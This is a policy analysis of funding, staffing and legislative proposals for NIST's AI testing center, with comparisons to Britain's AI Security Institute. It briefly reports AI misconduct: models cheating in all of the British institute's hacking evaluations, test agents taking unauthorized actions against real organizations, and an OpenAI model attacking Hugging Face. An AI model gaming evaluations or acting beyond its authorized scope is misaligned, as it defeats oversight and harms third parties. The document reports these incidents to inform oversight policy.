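### How cuts to the laboratories reach the center

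The administration's request would expand the center but cut funding for NIST's non-AI laboratory programs by 17 percent. Excluding earmarks, those programs had about $788 million in FY2026 and would have about $656 million under the request.

The cuts of $9 million to NIST's neutron research facility and about $30 million to quantum research would hardly affect the center, which needs neither to test a chatbot. The biotechnology cuts would affect it more, because the center has to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Computer scientists can't do that without a biologist to write realistic tasks and recognize when an answer that sounds expert would fail in a laboratory.

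None of the 34 new job titles is specifically for a biologist or chemist, although some of the general science posts could go to one. If the center does not hire its own specialists, it can borrow them from NIST's laboratories or pay a contractor such as SecureBio. The request would cut biotechnology funding by 35 percent, from an adjusted base of $58.4 million to $38 million. It keeps all 150 positions, so funding per position, which has to cover salaries, materials, equipment and outside research, would fall from about $389,000 to $253,000. The biologists could still give advice, at least at first, but they would have much less money for experiments that could show whether an AI test measures anything real.

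Cybersecurity would lose only 5 percent, so the center's hacking tests are less at risk. The largest cut in dollars, $52.9 million, would fall on fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement. The effect of that cut on the center is harder to predict. The case for AI testing at NIST rests on the agency's experience in making measurements that other people can repeat and trust, but much of that experience is with physical quantities, and it's unclear how much applies to language models.

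The administration says the cuts would let NIST concentrate on core measurement science that fits its priorities. It also accused the agency of "wasteful spending" (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). Moving money toward a fast-growing field makes some sense, but the request also cuts measurement science heavily, which makes the argument about concentrating on that work rather hard to follow.

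Tighter laboratory budgets would also give NIST's director a reason to spend less on the center than its ceiling allows. If Congress set the ceiling at $27 million, the director could give the center $15 million and use the rest for the laboratories. This reason would be slightly stronger under the House bill, which gives the laboratories even less than the administration requested.

### The House and Senate bills

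The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), reported on 15 May, would provide about $1.3 billion for NIST, compared with the $854 million that the administration requested. Almost all of the difference is $274.6 million in earmarks and $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The laboratories would receive $725.4 million, about $4 million less than in the request. If NIST spent the full $73 million that it requested for AI, its other laboratory programs would have $652 million left.

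McKenzie says the House bill would cut NIST's FY2026 budget by $160 million, excluding earmarks. The subcommittee that wrote the bill voted 8 to 6, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat opposed. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, said the bill would weaken American competitiveness by taking billions of dollars from science across several agencies.

The bill's paragraphs on NIST don't specify an amount for the center, because the House committee puts such instructions in its accompanying report, numbered 119-652 this year. The larger NIST total is therefore not evidence of support for the $27 million. That total could rise by hundreds of millions of dollars, as it did in FY2026, without any increase for AI testing.

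The Senate moved much later, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on 12 November 2026, including the one that funds NIST. The text of that bill is marked as a draft for the committee's use. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields that the money should support, but it has no figure for the center. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise opens with general support for AI research at NIST and the other science agencies.

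The Senate's $1.1 billion for NIST is less than the $1.184 billion the agency received in FY2026, excluding earmarks, but well above the administration's request. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* finds a similar pattern across most civilian research, where the Senate stayed near FY2026 levels while the administration sought deep cuts.

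If the House and Senate agree on a final law, their negotiators will write a joint statement, and its sentence about the center will matter more than anything in the committees' separate documents.

### Running on a stopgap

Congress did not finish work on any of this funding before FY2027 began. According to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026), the House passed a continuing resolution on 1 September 2026 that keeps the government open until 11 December. A budget of $10 million a year comes to about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December.

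*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another stopgap as the most likely next step. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills at this stage, only about a continuing resolution lasting until February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested 31 March. If Congress passed nothing, agencies would face their third funding lapse of 2026.

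A stopgap can include exceptions for particular programs, and the White House had sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wanted. Those Trapnell describes include money for defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires, but not for AI testing. Without an exception, the center has no new money for the 34 positions. An extension to 31 March would keep funding at the old rate for half the fiscal year. Even if Congress then approved the full $27 million, NIST would have six months to begin a hiring program it had planned for twelve.

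### Money approved but not spent

NIST does not always spend its AI money in the year it receives it. In FY2025 Congress provided $51 million for NIST's AI line, and the agency obligated $38.2 million, about three quarters. It had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 positions, so unfilled jobs probably explain part of the gap. The late budget may explain more of it, because Congress did not settle FY2025 funding until March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

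Unspent laboratory funds usually remain available until NIST uses them. The agency planned to obligate $70 million for AI in FY2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. The leftover funds may have helped pay for the $20 million MITRE award of December 2025, which NIST said would come from existing resources.

Some AI money went unspent in FY2025, so an opponent of a larger center could reasonably ask why NIST needs more. The figures cover all of NIST's AI work, though, so they don't show whether the center itself underspent. FY2025 was also a bad year to judge by, because the center changed its name, its leaders and many of its priorities. Still, if NIST can't hire quickly, a sudden large increase would mostly go to contractors or remain unspent.

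Delays can also come from above NIST. Congress required agencies to submit their FY2026 spending plans within 45 days of the law's enactment, which would have been early March. Gates and Szakal's June briefing still listed NIST's plan as under review by the executive branch. The Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend appropriated money, and the new Senate bills contain stronger reporting requirements in response.

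The center is also supposed to have received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration runs this fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' computer systems. Agencies are generally expected to repay at least some of the money. NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration "for IT modernization" in FY2025 and no such transfer in FY2026. This could be one installment of the loan, but the entry mentions neither the fund nor the center, and the money could have been for computer systems elsewhere in NIST.

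In June 2026, when the House Science Committee took up the bill to authorize the center, Lofgren proposed an amendment to authorize "appropriations and reimbursement of loans", then withdrew it. This suggests that the center has a loan to repay, since she would otherwise have had little reason to mention loans. If so, the loan gave the center more to spend in its early years but leaves it less for later ones. Repaying the full $10 million from the center's own allocation would take an entire year's budget.

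## What would an adequately equipped public center cost?

The administration requested $27 million for the center for FY2027, compared with its usual $10 million, but most outside estimates of what the center needs start at around $60 million a year. In the most detailed estimate, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2026 that a "limited" version of the center would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

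The think tank started from the tasks the administration had already given the center, mainly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and estimated how many people each would require. The plan only recommends these tasks. Anyone who thinks the plan gives the center too much to do will find $84 million too high, even if the calculation is correct.

### How the $84 million adds up

The Institute for Progress sorted the jobs into four workstreams, which together cost $52 million. The remaining $32 million pays for support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. In the table below, the first four sums are the think tank's own. The other sums come from applying its percentages to the $84 million total, and the staff numbers come from dividing by its cost per employee, so both are approximate.

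| Item | Annual cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI developments and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead, at 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million | – |
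| Contracts and grants, at 10% of everything above | $7.1 million | – |
| Computing, at 8% of the same base | $5.7 million | – |
| Total | $84 million | about 185 |

Each technical employee costs about $350,000. That is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's other internal costs. The multiplier comes from NIST's budget.

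At that rate, $10 million pays for about 28 technical employees and leaves nothing for computing. They could design tests but would have to borrow machines to run them. If the center divided the $10 million in the same proportions as the full estimate, it could afford about 22 employees, $850,000 of contracts and $680,000 of computing. The center's actual size is probably similar. The British government's AI Security Institute has a little over 100 technical employees, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its staff at more than three times the American center's.

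In its budget request, NIST seeks $16 million to add 34 positions, or about $470,000 per position including contracts and grants. That is close to the think tank's full estimate, which comes to about $454,000 per employee on the same basis.

The support staff figures are harder to reconcile. The Institute for Progress says it allowed one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, but its total implies about one for every four. The stated ratios would lower the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The think tank describes $84 million as "at least" what the center needs in its summary but "up to" that amount in its appendix, and the appendix seems more accurate.

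The limited version is nearly the same size as the administration's request. It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or to help companies prepare for AI-related security incidents. The administration wrote its request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier models.

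### Assumptions that could raise the cost

The think tank applied one salary to everybody, which it acknowledges is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. These errors partly cancel out. A more serious problem is that the salary may not attract enough good researchers. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the normal federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Doubling the salaries of everyone in the four workstreams would cost about $29 million a year before overhead. The ordinary pay rules would not allow this, but the figure gives an idea of the pay gap.

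The assumption about computing is probably the weakest. The British AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* tested AI agents on the same tasks with different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. More tokens let an agent work longer, correct its mistakes or try again. Agents solved about 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the most capable models reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a human an estimated 14 hours, up from about two. A center that saves money by stopping its tests early may therefore report that a dangerous model is fairly harmless.

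The cost of testing models is easy to underestimate. Suppose the center gives a model 100 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each, and pays $5 per million tokens. The test costs $12,500 if each attempt uses 2.5 million tokens, and $250,000 if each uses 50 million. Testing a dozen models a year in two subjects at the higher token count would cost $6 million, more than the whole computing budget in the $84 million estimate. These prices are illustrative, and a developer might give the center free access to its model.

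A center could also save money. The British researchers found that extra tokens made little difference on a set of healthcare questions, where a model can't easily check its own work. They are trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and their institute has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Falling prices may help less than expected. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had dropped sharply, but the cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen because people want to test larger models that reason at greater length.

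Even a large error in computing's share would not drastically change the estimate, though. Tripling that share from 8 to 24 percent would add about $11 million, for a total of roughly $95 million.

The Institute for Progress also expects a finished test to last "many years" without a major update, so the 70 people who develop tests and standards could gradually move to other work, such as running the tests. This may be realistic for some subjects, but hacking tests seem to become outdated much faster. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the British institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. If today's models can complete one-hour tasks, a test with eight-hour tasks would last three doublings,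 or about 14 months at the estimated rate. The center would need to keep its developers working on tests while hiring others to run them.

Every new release adds work too, because evaluators have to adapt the test setup to the model and then read long records of what it did. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so evaluators can't rely on the score alone. If the number of models worth testing doubled and the monitoring team doubled with it, the American center would need about $18 million more a year, including overhead, contracts and computing.

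Secure facilities could cost more than any of this. The British institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations, and it has since tightened its security. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger American center with high-security computing, at a cost of $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million for set-up. The Institute for Progress includes no comparable set-up cost.

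### A cheaper estimate with more contracting

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, puts the cost at $59.2 million a year. Of that, $34.2 million would go to 100 employees, $20 million to contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million to computing. The staff would include ten hacking experts, ten biology experts, ten people looking for Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and 20 general evaluation and AI scientists.

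Egan and colleagues assume almost the same cost per employee as the Institute for Progress, $342,000. This is weak confirmation, because both teams multiplied a salary near the top of the federal scale by 1.8. They disagree about how many people the center should employ and how much outside work it should buy. Egan and colleagues would spend about a third of the budget on contracts, grants, events and travel, whereas the Institute for Progress would spend less than a tenth on contracts and grants. The center Egan and colleagues propose, the cheaper of the two, would therefore depend more on outsiders and have fewer employees to check their work.

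Representative Jay Obernolte gave a higher estimate at a hearing in July 2026, saying the amount "truly needed when the dust settles" would be closer to $100 million. He had acknowledged, when withdrawing an amendment for that sum, that nobody could yet know the exact amount. His bill authorizes $20 million a year, but Transformer reports that this was the most House rules would allow, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks the center needs.

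### What Britain gets for its money

The closest real example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned that amount for 2025–26 and £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the following four years. The dollar figures use the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

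Transformer describes the British budget as "almost six times" the American one. Other comparisons give a ratio of eight or more, mainly because they start from a different American figure:

| British budget | Compared with $15 million | Compared with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($88 million) | 5.9 times | 8.8 times |
| £60 million ($80 million) | 5.3 times | 8 times |

The New York Times counts only the center's annual allocation from Congress, while Transformer adds one year's share of the center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Egan and colleagues report that by November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 percent of the loan and repaid 20 percent, and that borrowers from the fund usually have to repay in full within five years. Transformer's larger figure is a reasonable estimate of what the center could spend in 2026, but the Times's figure better measures what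 the government had committed to it.

Both ratios probably understate the difference in resources, because the British institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its funding. But if Congress approved the full $27 million, the British budget would be only about three times the American one.

Britain has received a lot of testing for this money. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In 2026 it found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind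 closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Such measurements help a government estimate how long it has to prepare for a new capability.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The difference may reflect the British institute's larger budget, but published findings aren't a fair measure of what the extra money buys. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the American center from publishing its assessments in June 2026, though a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared later that summer.

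The Institute for Progress based its $84 million estimate partly on British staffing levels, so the British institute's size also does not independently support that estimate. The British institute does show that a government can get useful work by spending roughly this much on AI testing. But it can't force a company to fix anything, and its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times.

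### Would more money bring in the experts?

The White House has accepted that recruitment is a problem. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026. His written testimony, *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (Kratsios 2026), focused on reforming research funding and did not mention the center. The center came up only when Obernolte asked whether it had enough resources.

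"I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios replied, as quoted in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government struggles to recruit in general, and that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service. He endorsed more money in principle, but his reported answers don't include a sum or a proposal to change federal pay.

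The $84 million estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary pay scale. NIST can pay more for some senior scientific and technical posts, and the Institute for Progress expects the center to do so for its team leaders and senior researchers. The House Science Committee's substitute text for Obernolte's bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would also let the Secretary of Commerce appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them as much as the Vice President, roughly $290,000.

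This exception would cost very little. Paying all 15 experts the maximum instead of the top of the ordinary scale would add about $1.4 million a year in salaries. With the bill's $20 million a year, these experts could make up a third of the center's staff, but with $84 million they would be fewer than one in ten. Even the Vice President's salary is well below what a new PhD can often earn at an AI company.

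Still, the British experience suggests that the government doesn't have to match industry pay. Apart from senior leaders, the British institute's staff earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the ordinary limit on American government pay. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and an ability to attract talent. Kratsios's tours of duty could appeal to similar people, but those who plan to return to industry may test a future employer's product.

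Some obstacles to hiring have little to do with salary. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists slow hiring and divestment rules alongside pay caps. Divestment means selling shares that would create a conflict of interest, which can be extremely expensive for AI researchers. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026, and no plausible government salary would make up for missing that gain.

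The center also has a smaller pool of candidates because it hires only U.S. citizens. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who could have taken a technology job in San Francisco, leads the British institute's team for attacking models.

Job security is another difficulty. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked Kratsios how the administration could recruit technologists after firing so many in 2025 (Government Executive, 2026). In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. A researcher deciding whether to give up a well-paid job would probably take the firings and Burns's removal into account.

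NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. NIST doesn't give a reason, but a shortage of money would explain it. More funding would let the center open positions, and judging by the British example, some very good people would likely apply. Filling 185 positions quickly would be much harder without a faster hiring process and some confidence that the jobs would last.

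### What the full budget still leaves to others

Even with $84 million, the center would rely on others for some of the work. The Institute for Progress assigns few people to tests of general capabilities, such as coding or reasoning, because it thinks companies already do them well. It expects researchers outside government to do much of the work on detecting hidden backdoors and making models resistant to attack, which are still unsolved problems. Other federal agencies, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, would help develop the tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive risks.

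Leaving general tests to companies saves money, but the British work on token limits shows that a company can honestly report a score that understates its model's abilities because it stopped the test early. The center would need to know how the company ran the test, and ideally repeat part of it. The Institute for Progress says in a note that the center should still run and review some general tests as an independent evaluator, but it budgets few people for this.

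Specialist evaluators could do some of this work. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models can copy themselves and operate without human help, and Apollo Research in London looks for deceptive behavior. The center could pay them from the $7.1 million for contracts and grants, but that sum would also have to cover every other outside expert the center needed.

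## What do lawmakers want the center to become?

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would put the center into law. But lawmakers have different goals for the center. Some want it to study Chinese AI, while others want it to help private developers, work with the intelligence agencies, or watch for signs that AI has begun to improve itself. Two senators want to put federal testing in a different department. Even the bill's sponsor thinks it authorizes only about a fifth of the money the center needs.

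### Studying Chinese AI

The leaders of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued for a China mission while the center was still the AI Safety Institute. On 23 May 2025 the chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, asked Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick to expand the institute's role. According to the House China Committee (2025), they saw R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, as a wake-up call. Their committee had investigated DeepSeek and found that Americans' private data was flowing to China and that the model's answers followed Chinese law. The committee also suspected DeepSeek of copying American technology through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

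The two members wanted the institute to assess the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones. They also wanted it to help companies prevent theft and to plan for possible developments in the competition between the two countries. The center has since done much of the testing they asked for, including several evaluations of DeepSeek's models. Planning for what a rival country might do is a more unusual job for a measurement agency, and intelligence analysts are probably better at it.

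Testing Chinese models is the easiest mission for both parties to support, since no American company has to cooperate with the tests or act on the results. But the center could do this work well and still learn little about the most capable models, which are American and mostly closed.

### Working with the security agencies and private developers

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, worried in 2026 that the administration was pushing the center aside. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers. On 26 June Budd wrote to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael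 Kratsios. In the letter, published by Sen. Budd's office (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but asked the officials to let the center keep working alongside the security agencies and, where possible, publish its research.

Budd's main reason was that the center helps the private sector. He described a "competitive ecosystem" of researchers and testing organizations, and argued that the center's work helps outside groups and AI companies understand advanced models better. On this view, a stronger center would improve private evaluators' work rather than compete with it. That would require the center to share its methods and findings. If most of its work became classified, outside evaluators would learn very little from it.

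On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties had proposed another supporting role for the center. Their letter to Cairncross, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), responded to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99 percent of those flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. The members wanted CISA to lead the effort to fix such flaws, with NIST and the center helping to evaluate models, write technical standards and decide how trusted defenders could get early access.

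They also wanted a permanent process for spotting sudden jumps in AI capabilities, building on the multi-agency evaluations the center already led. For hacking, officials would measure which kinds of flaws a model can reliably find, how many tokens it uses per useful attack or repair, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. The results would help officials judge whether releasing a model more widely would help defenders or attackers more. This would be demanding work for an office that can afford about 22 employees, and the members did not request more money for it.

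Americans for Responsible Innovation and other outside groups did ask for more in an April 2026 letter to House appropriators. They argued that the federal government needs good technical standards and objective tests before it can have an effective system for governing AI.

### Watching for AI that improves itself

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, supported the June executive order on AI and hacking and saw it as a blueprint for handling other national security threats. But he also wanted federal agencies to consider the risk that AI might become able to improve itself without human help, and to account for it in any voluntary testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

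Later that month, the House Science Committee added a similar provision to its bill at the request of George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) adds autonomous AI research and development to the risks that the center may test for under agreements with companies, but only "as considered practicable and appropriate". The committee's summary is stronger, suggesting that the center would have to evaluate autonomous AI research. The amendment separately requires the center to follow trends in how much AI systems can contribute to scientific breakthroughs.

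This mission would depend more on the companies than the China mission does. The center can test whether a model is good at research tasks, but the best evidence of self-improvement is probably inside the companies, in how much of the companies' research the models do and how much they speed it up. A voluntary agreement to test a finished model might not cover any of that evidence.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

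Jay Obernolte introduced the committee's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026. His cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the Science Committee. Obernolte, Foushee and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had all signed the 2023 letter criticizing NIST's plans for AI safety grants.

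The bill would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. Its abbreviation would return to CAISI from CAISSI, which the administration had used during the autumn.

At the markup, the House Science Committee replaced the original bill with a substitute text. Most of the duties in the substitute match the center's current work. The center would sign voluntary agreements to test companies' models, evaluate American and foreign systems, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would also check whether companies were following those standards and, if not, what was stopping them. Companies with a proven ability to evaluate advanced AI could also sign agreements, so the agreements could include private testing firms as well as developers.

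The bill would let the center's agreements cover classified as well as unclassified evaluations, whereas its current mandate is to lead unclassified ones. It would also require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Transformer reports that the center played only a marginal part in the administration's 2026 decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although its staff had apparently tested one of the models shortly before. The bill would include the director in such discussions but wouldn't require anyone to take the director's advice.

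The bill also restricts what governments can do with information that companies give the center. The center could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more on these terms, but the restriction is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's idea of the center as a source of tools for the agencies that regulate particular industries. If a developer told the center about a dangerous flaw in a medical AI system, a health regulator might be unable to act on that information. The regulator could still use the center's general testing methods. It is less clear whether the regulator could use the score from a test that the center ran with a company's help, because the center would have produced the score but relied on the company's information to do so.

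The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. It would also give the center a basis in statute, which it now lacks, but the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, that section would expire in December 2031, nine months before the end of fiscal year 2032.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, but "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". That seems about right given the funding. The greater benefit to the center might be stability, which could help it recruit.

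### What the committee accepted and postponed

The House Science Committee's record of the meeting where members amended the bill (the markup) lists seven proposed changes to the substitute text. Members accepted three by voice vote, and sponsors withdrew the other four.

| Proposed by | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Foster, Democrat | Develop standards for AI agents | Accepted |
| Foushee | Include research on explaining how AI systems work | Accepted |
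| Whitesides | Evaluate autonomous AI research | Accepted |
| Foushee | Add assessments of AI's safety for children | Withdrawn |
| Obernolte | Authorize $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Obernolte | Let the center hire as many technical experts as it needs | Withdrawn |
| Lofgren | Authorize appropriations and the repayment of loans | Withdrawn |

Every change the committee accepted gave the center more to do. The committee did not adopt the two proposals that would have given the center substantially more money and staff, so the bill came out of the meeting with a wider gap between the center's duties and its resources.

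Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the responsibilities in his bill, according to Roll Call. He withdrew his $100 million amendment but said lawmakers would have a better idea of the right amount when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew his amendment to remove the limit of 15 specially paid experts, conceding that the right number was not yet clear. The limit doesn't apply to ordinary employees.

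Babin agreed that the center should have more than $20 million but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors to "get that number right". Lofgren said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, FedScoop reported. The committee approved the smaller sum even though its two leaders and the bill's sponsor all wanted a larger one.

A House funding rule may explain this. According to Transformer, which cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, the rule stops a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. In this case the ceiling was $20 million, the same amount as in the bill. The ceiling is probably meant to stop policy committees from promising money that appropriators have not agreed to provide. A bill authorizing $100 million might have won the committee's approval but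 failed to reach the House floor, which would fit Babin's warning.

Transformer also reports that the rule stopped the funding amendments before members could formally introduce them, but the committee's record shows that Obernolte offered the $100 million proposal as amendment 074 and then withdrew it, as Roll Call reported. The record doesn't include his reason, though it could still be the ceiling.

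The authorized $20 million is also less than the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027. Appropriators could still give the center more, but opponents of the request could point out that Congress itself had chosen the lower amount.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and again argued for raising its budget to about $100 million a year.

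The incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of its own model, and that the government needs people who can understand how it happened. It is weaker evidence that $100 million for the center would have prevented the attack. The attack arose from a test OpenAI was running, while the center's agreements mainly give it access to models for its own evaluations. With more money, the center would still not necessarily have had anyone watching OpenAI's test, or the power to stop it.

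Public testing can go wrong in similar ways, as the British institute found in its own hacking test. So the Hugging Face attack may be a better argument for funding secure testing facilities than for running more tests.

Obernolte wanted a better-equipped partner for the industry, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, responded to the same attack with an investigation to hold OpenAI accountable. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Hawley sent the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions and described its conduct as "reckless".

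### Should testing leave NIST?

H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the secretary of commerce to study moving the center out of NIST. The study would cover only whether to transfer the center to another agency within the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. It could also recommend more money and new powers. If the secretary conducted the study, the department would have to send it to the House and Senate committees within 30 days.

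Transformer's sources said that some lawmakers had discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department. These lawmakers saw a possible conflict between testing for danger and the Commerce Department's main mission of promoting economic growth. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which would help with classified work and the cost of computing. The War Department knows more about military use, and the State Department about diplomacy.

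Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would go further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would create a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department instead of expanding the voluntary one at NIST. The mandate matters more than the choice of department, because a developer can decline to work with NIST but would have to take part in the senators' program. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

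The Energy Department's experience with nuclear weapons makes it a plausible place to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Moving all AI testing there would be harder to justify, because a new program would have to rebuild NIST's relationships with companies while hiring from the same small group of experts. The transfer could easily take a year or two, which is a long time in this field.

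The draft Great American AI Act would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations to audit AI developers. In October 2026, Reuters cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House.

### The case for keeping it small

Few lawmakers have argued openly against a larger center. Concerns about its growth are easiest to see in the limits that supporters put in H.R. 9363 and in how they describe those limits.

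The most obvious objection to a larger center is its cost. Babin was cautious about the bill's progress because he was concerned about what the rest of the House would accept. A larger center would probably also leave less money for NIST's other laboratory programs. Before authorizing $100 million, it is reasonable to ask for proof that the center can spend $20 million well.

The bill requires the center's director to ensure "no unnecessary duplication" of the AI work that federal law already assigns to NIST. That wording leaves room for useful duplication, since a second test of the same model can expose a mistake in the first. But unnecessary duplication has become a more serious concern since the June executive order gave other agencies their own role in testing models for hacking ability. Congress could end up paying both the NSA and the center to build similar tests, with neither allowed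 to see all of the other's results.

The fear that voluntary testing will turn into licensing goes back at least to the center's renaming in 2025. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The House Science Committee addressed this fear in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, where it wrote that H.R. 9363 "preserves NIST's nonregulatory role" by denying the center any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.

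A later Congress could remove that protection. H.R. 9363 would also have the center define which AI systems have implications for national or economic security, and a future law could require a license for those systems. Opponents of licensing are right that a permanent testing office would make licensing easier to introduce. But if the government ever decided to regulate and couldn't test models itself, it would have to rely on the companies or on private auditors, and it might well write worse rules.

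### Cruz and the Senate

Senator Ted Cruz may have changed his position the most. In 2024 he resisted authorizing the AI Safety Institute. His letter to RAND that September suggests that this was partly because he distrusted some of the people shaping federal AI policy.

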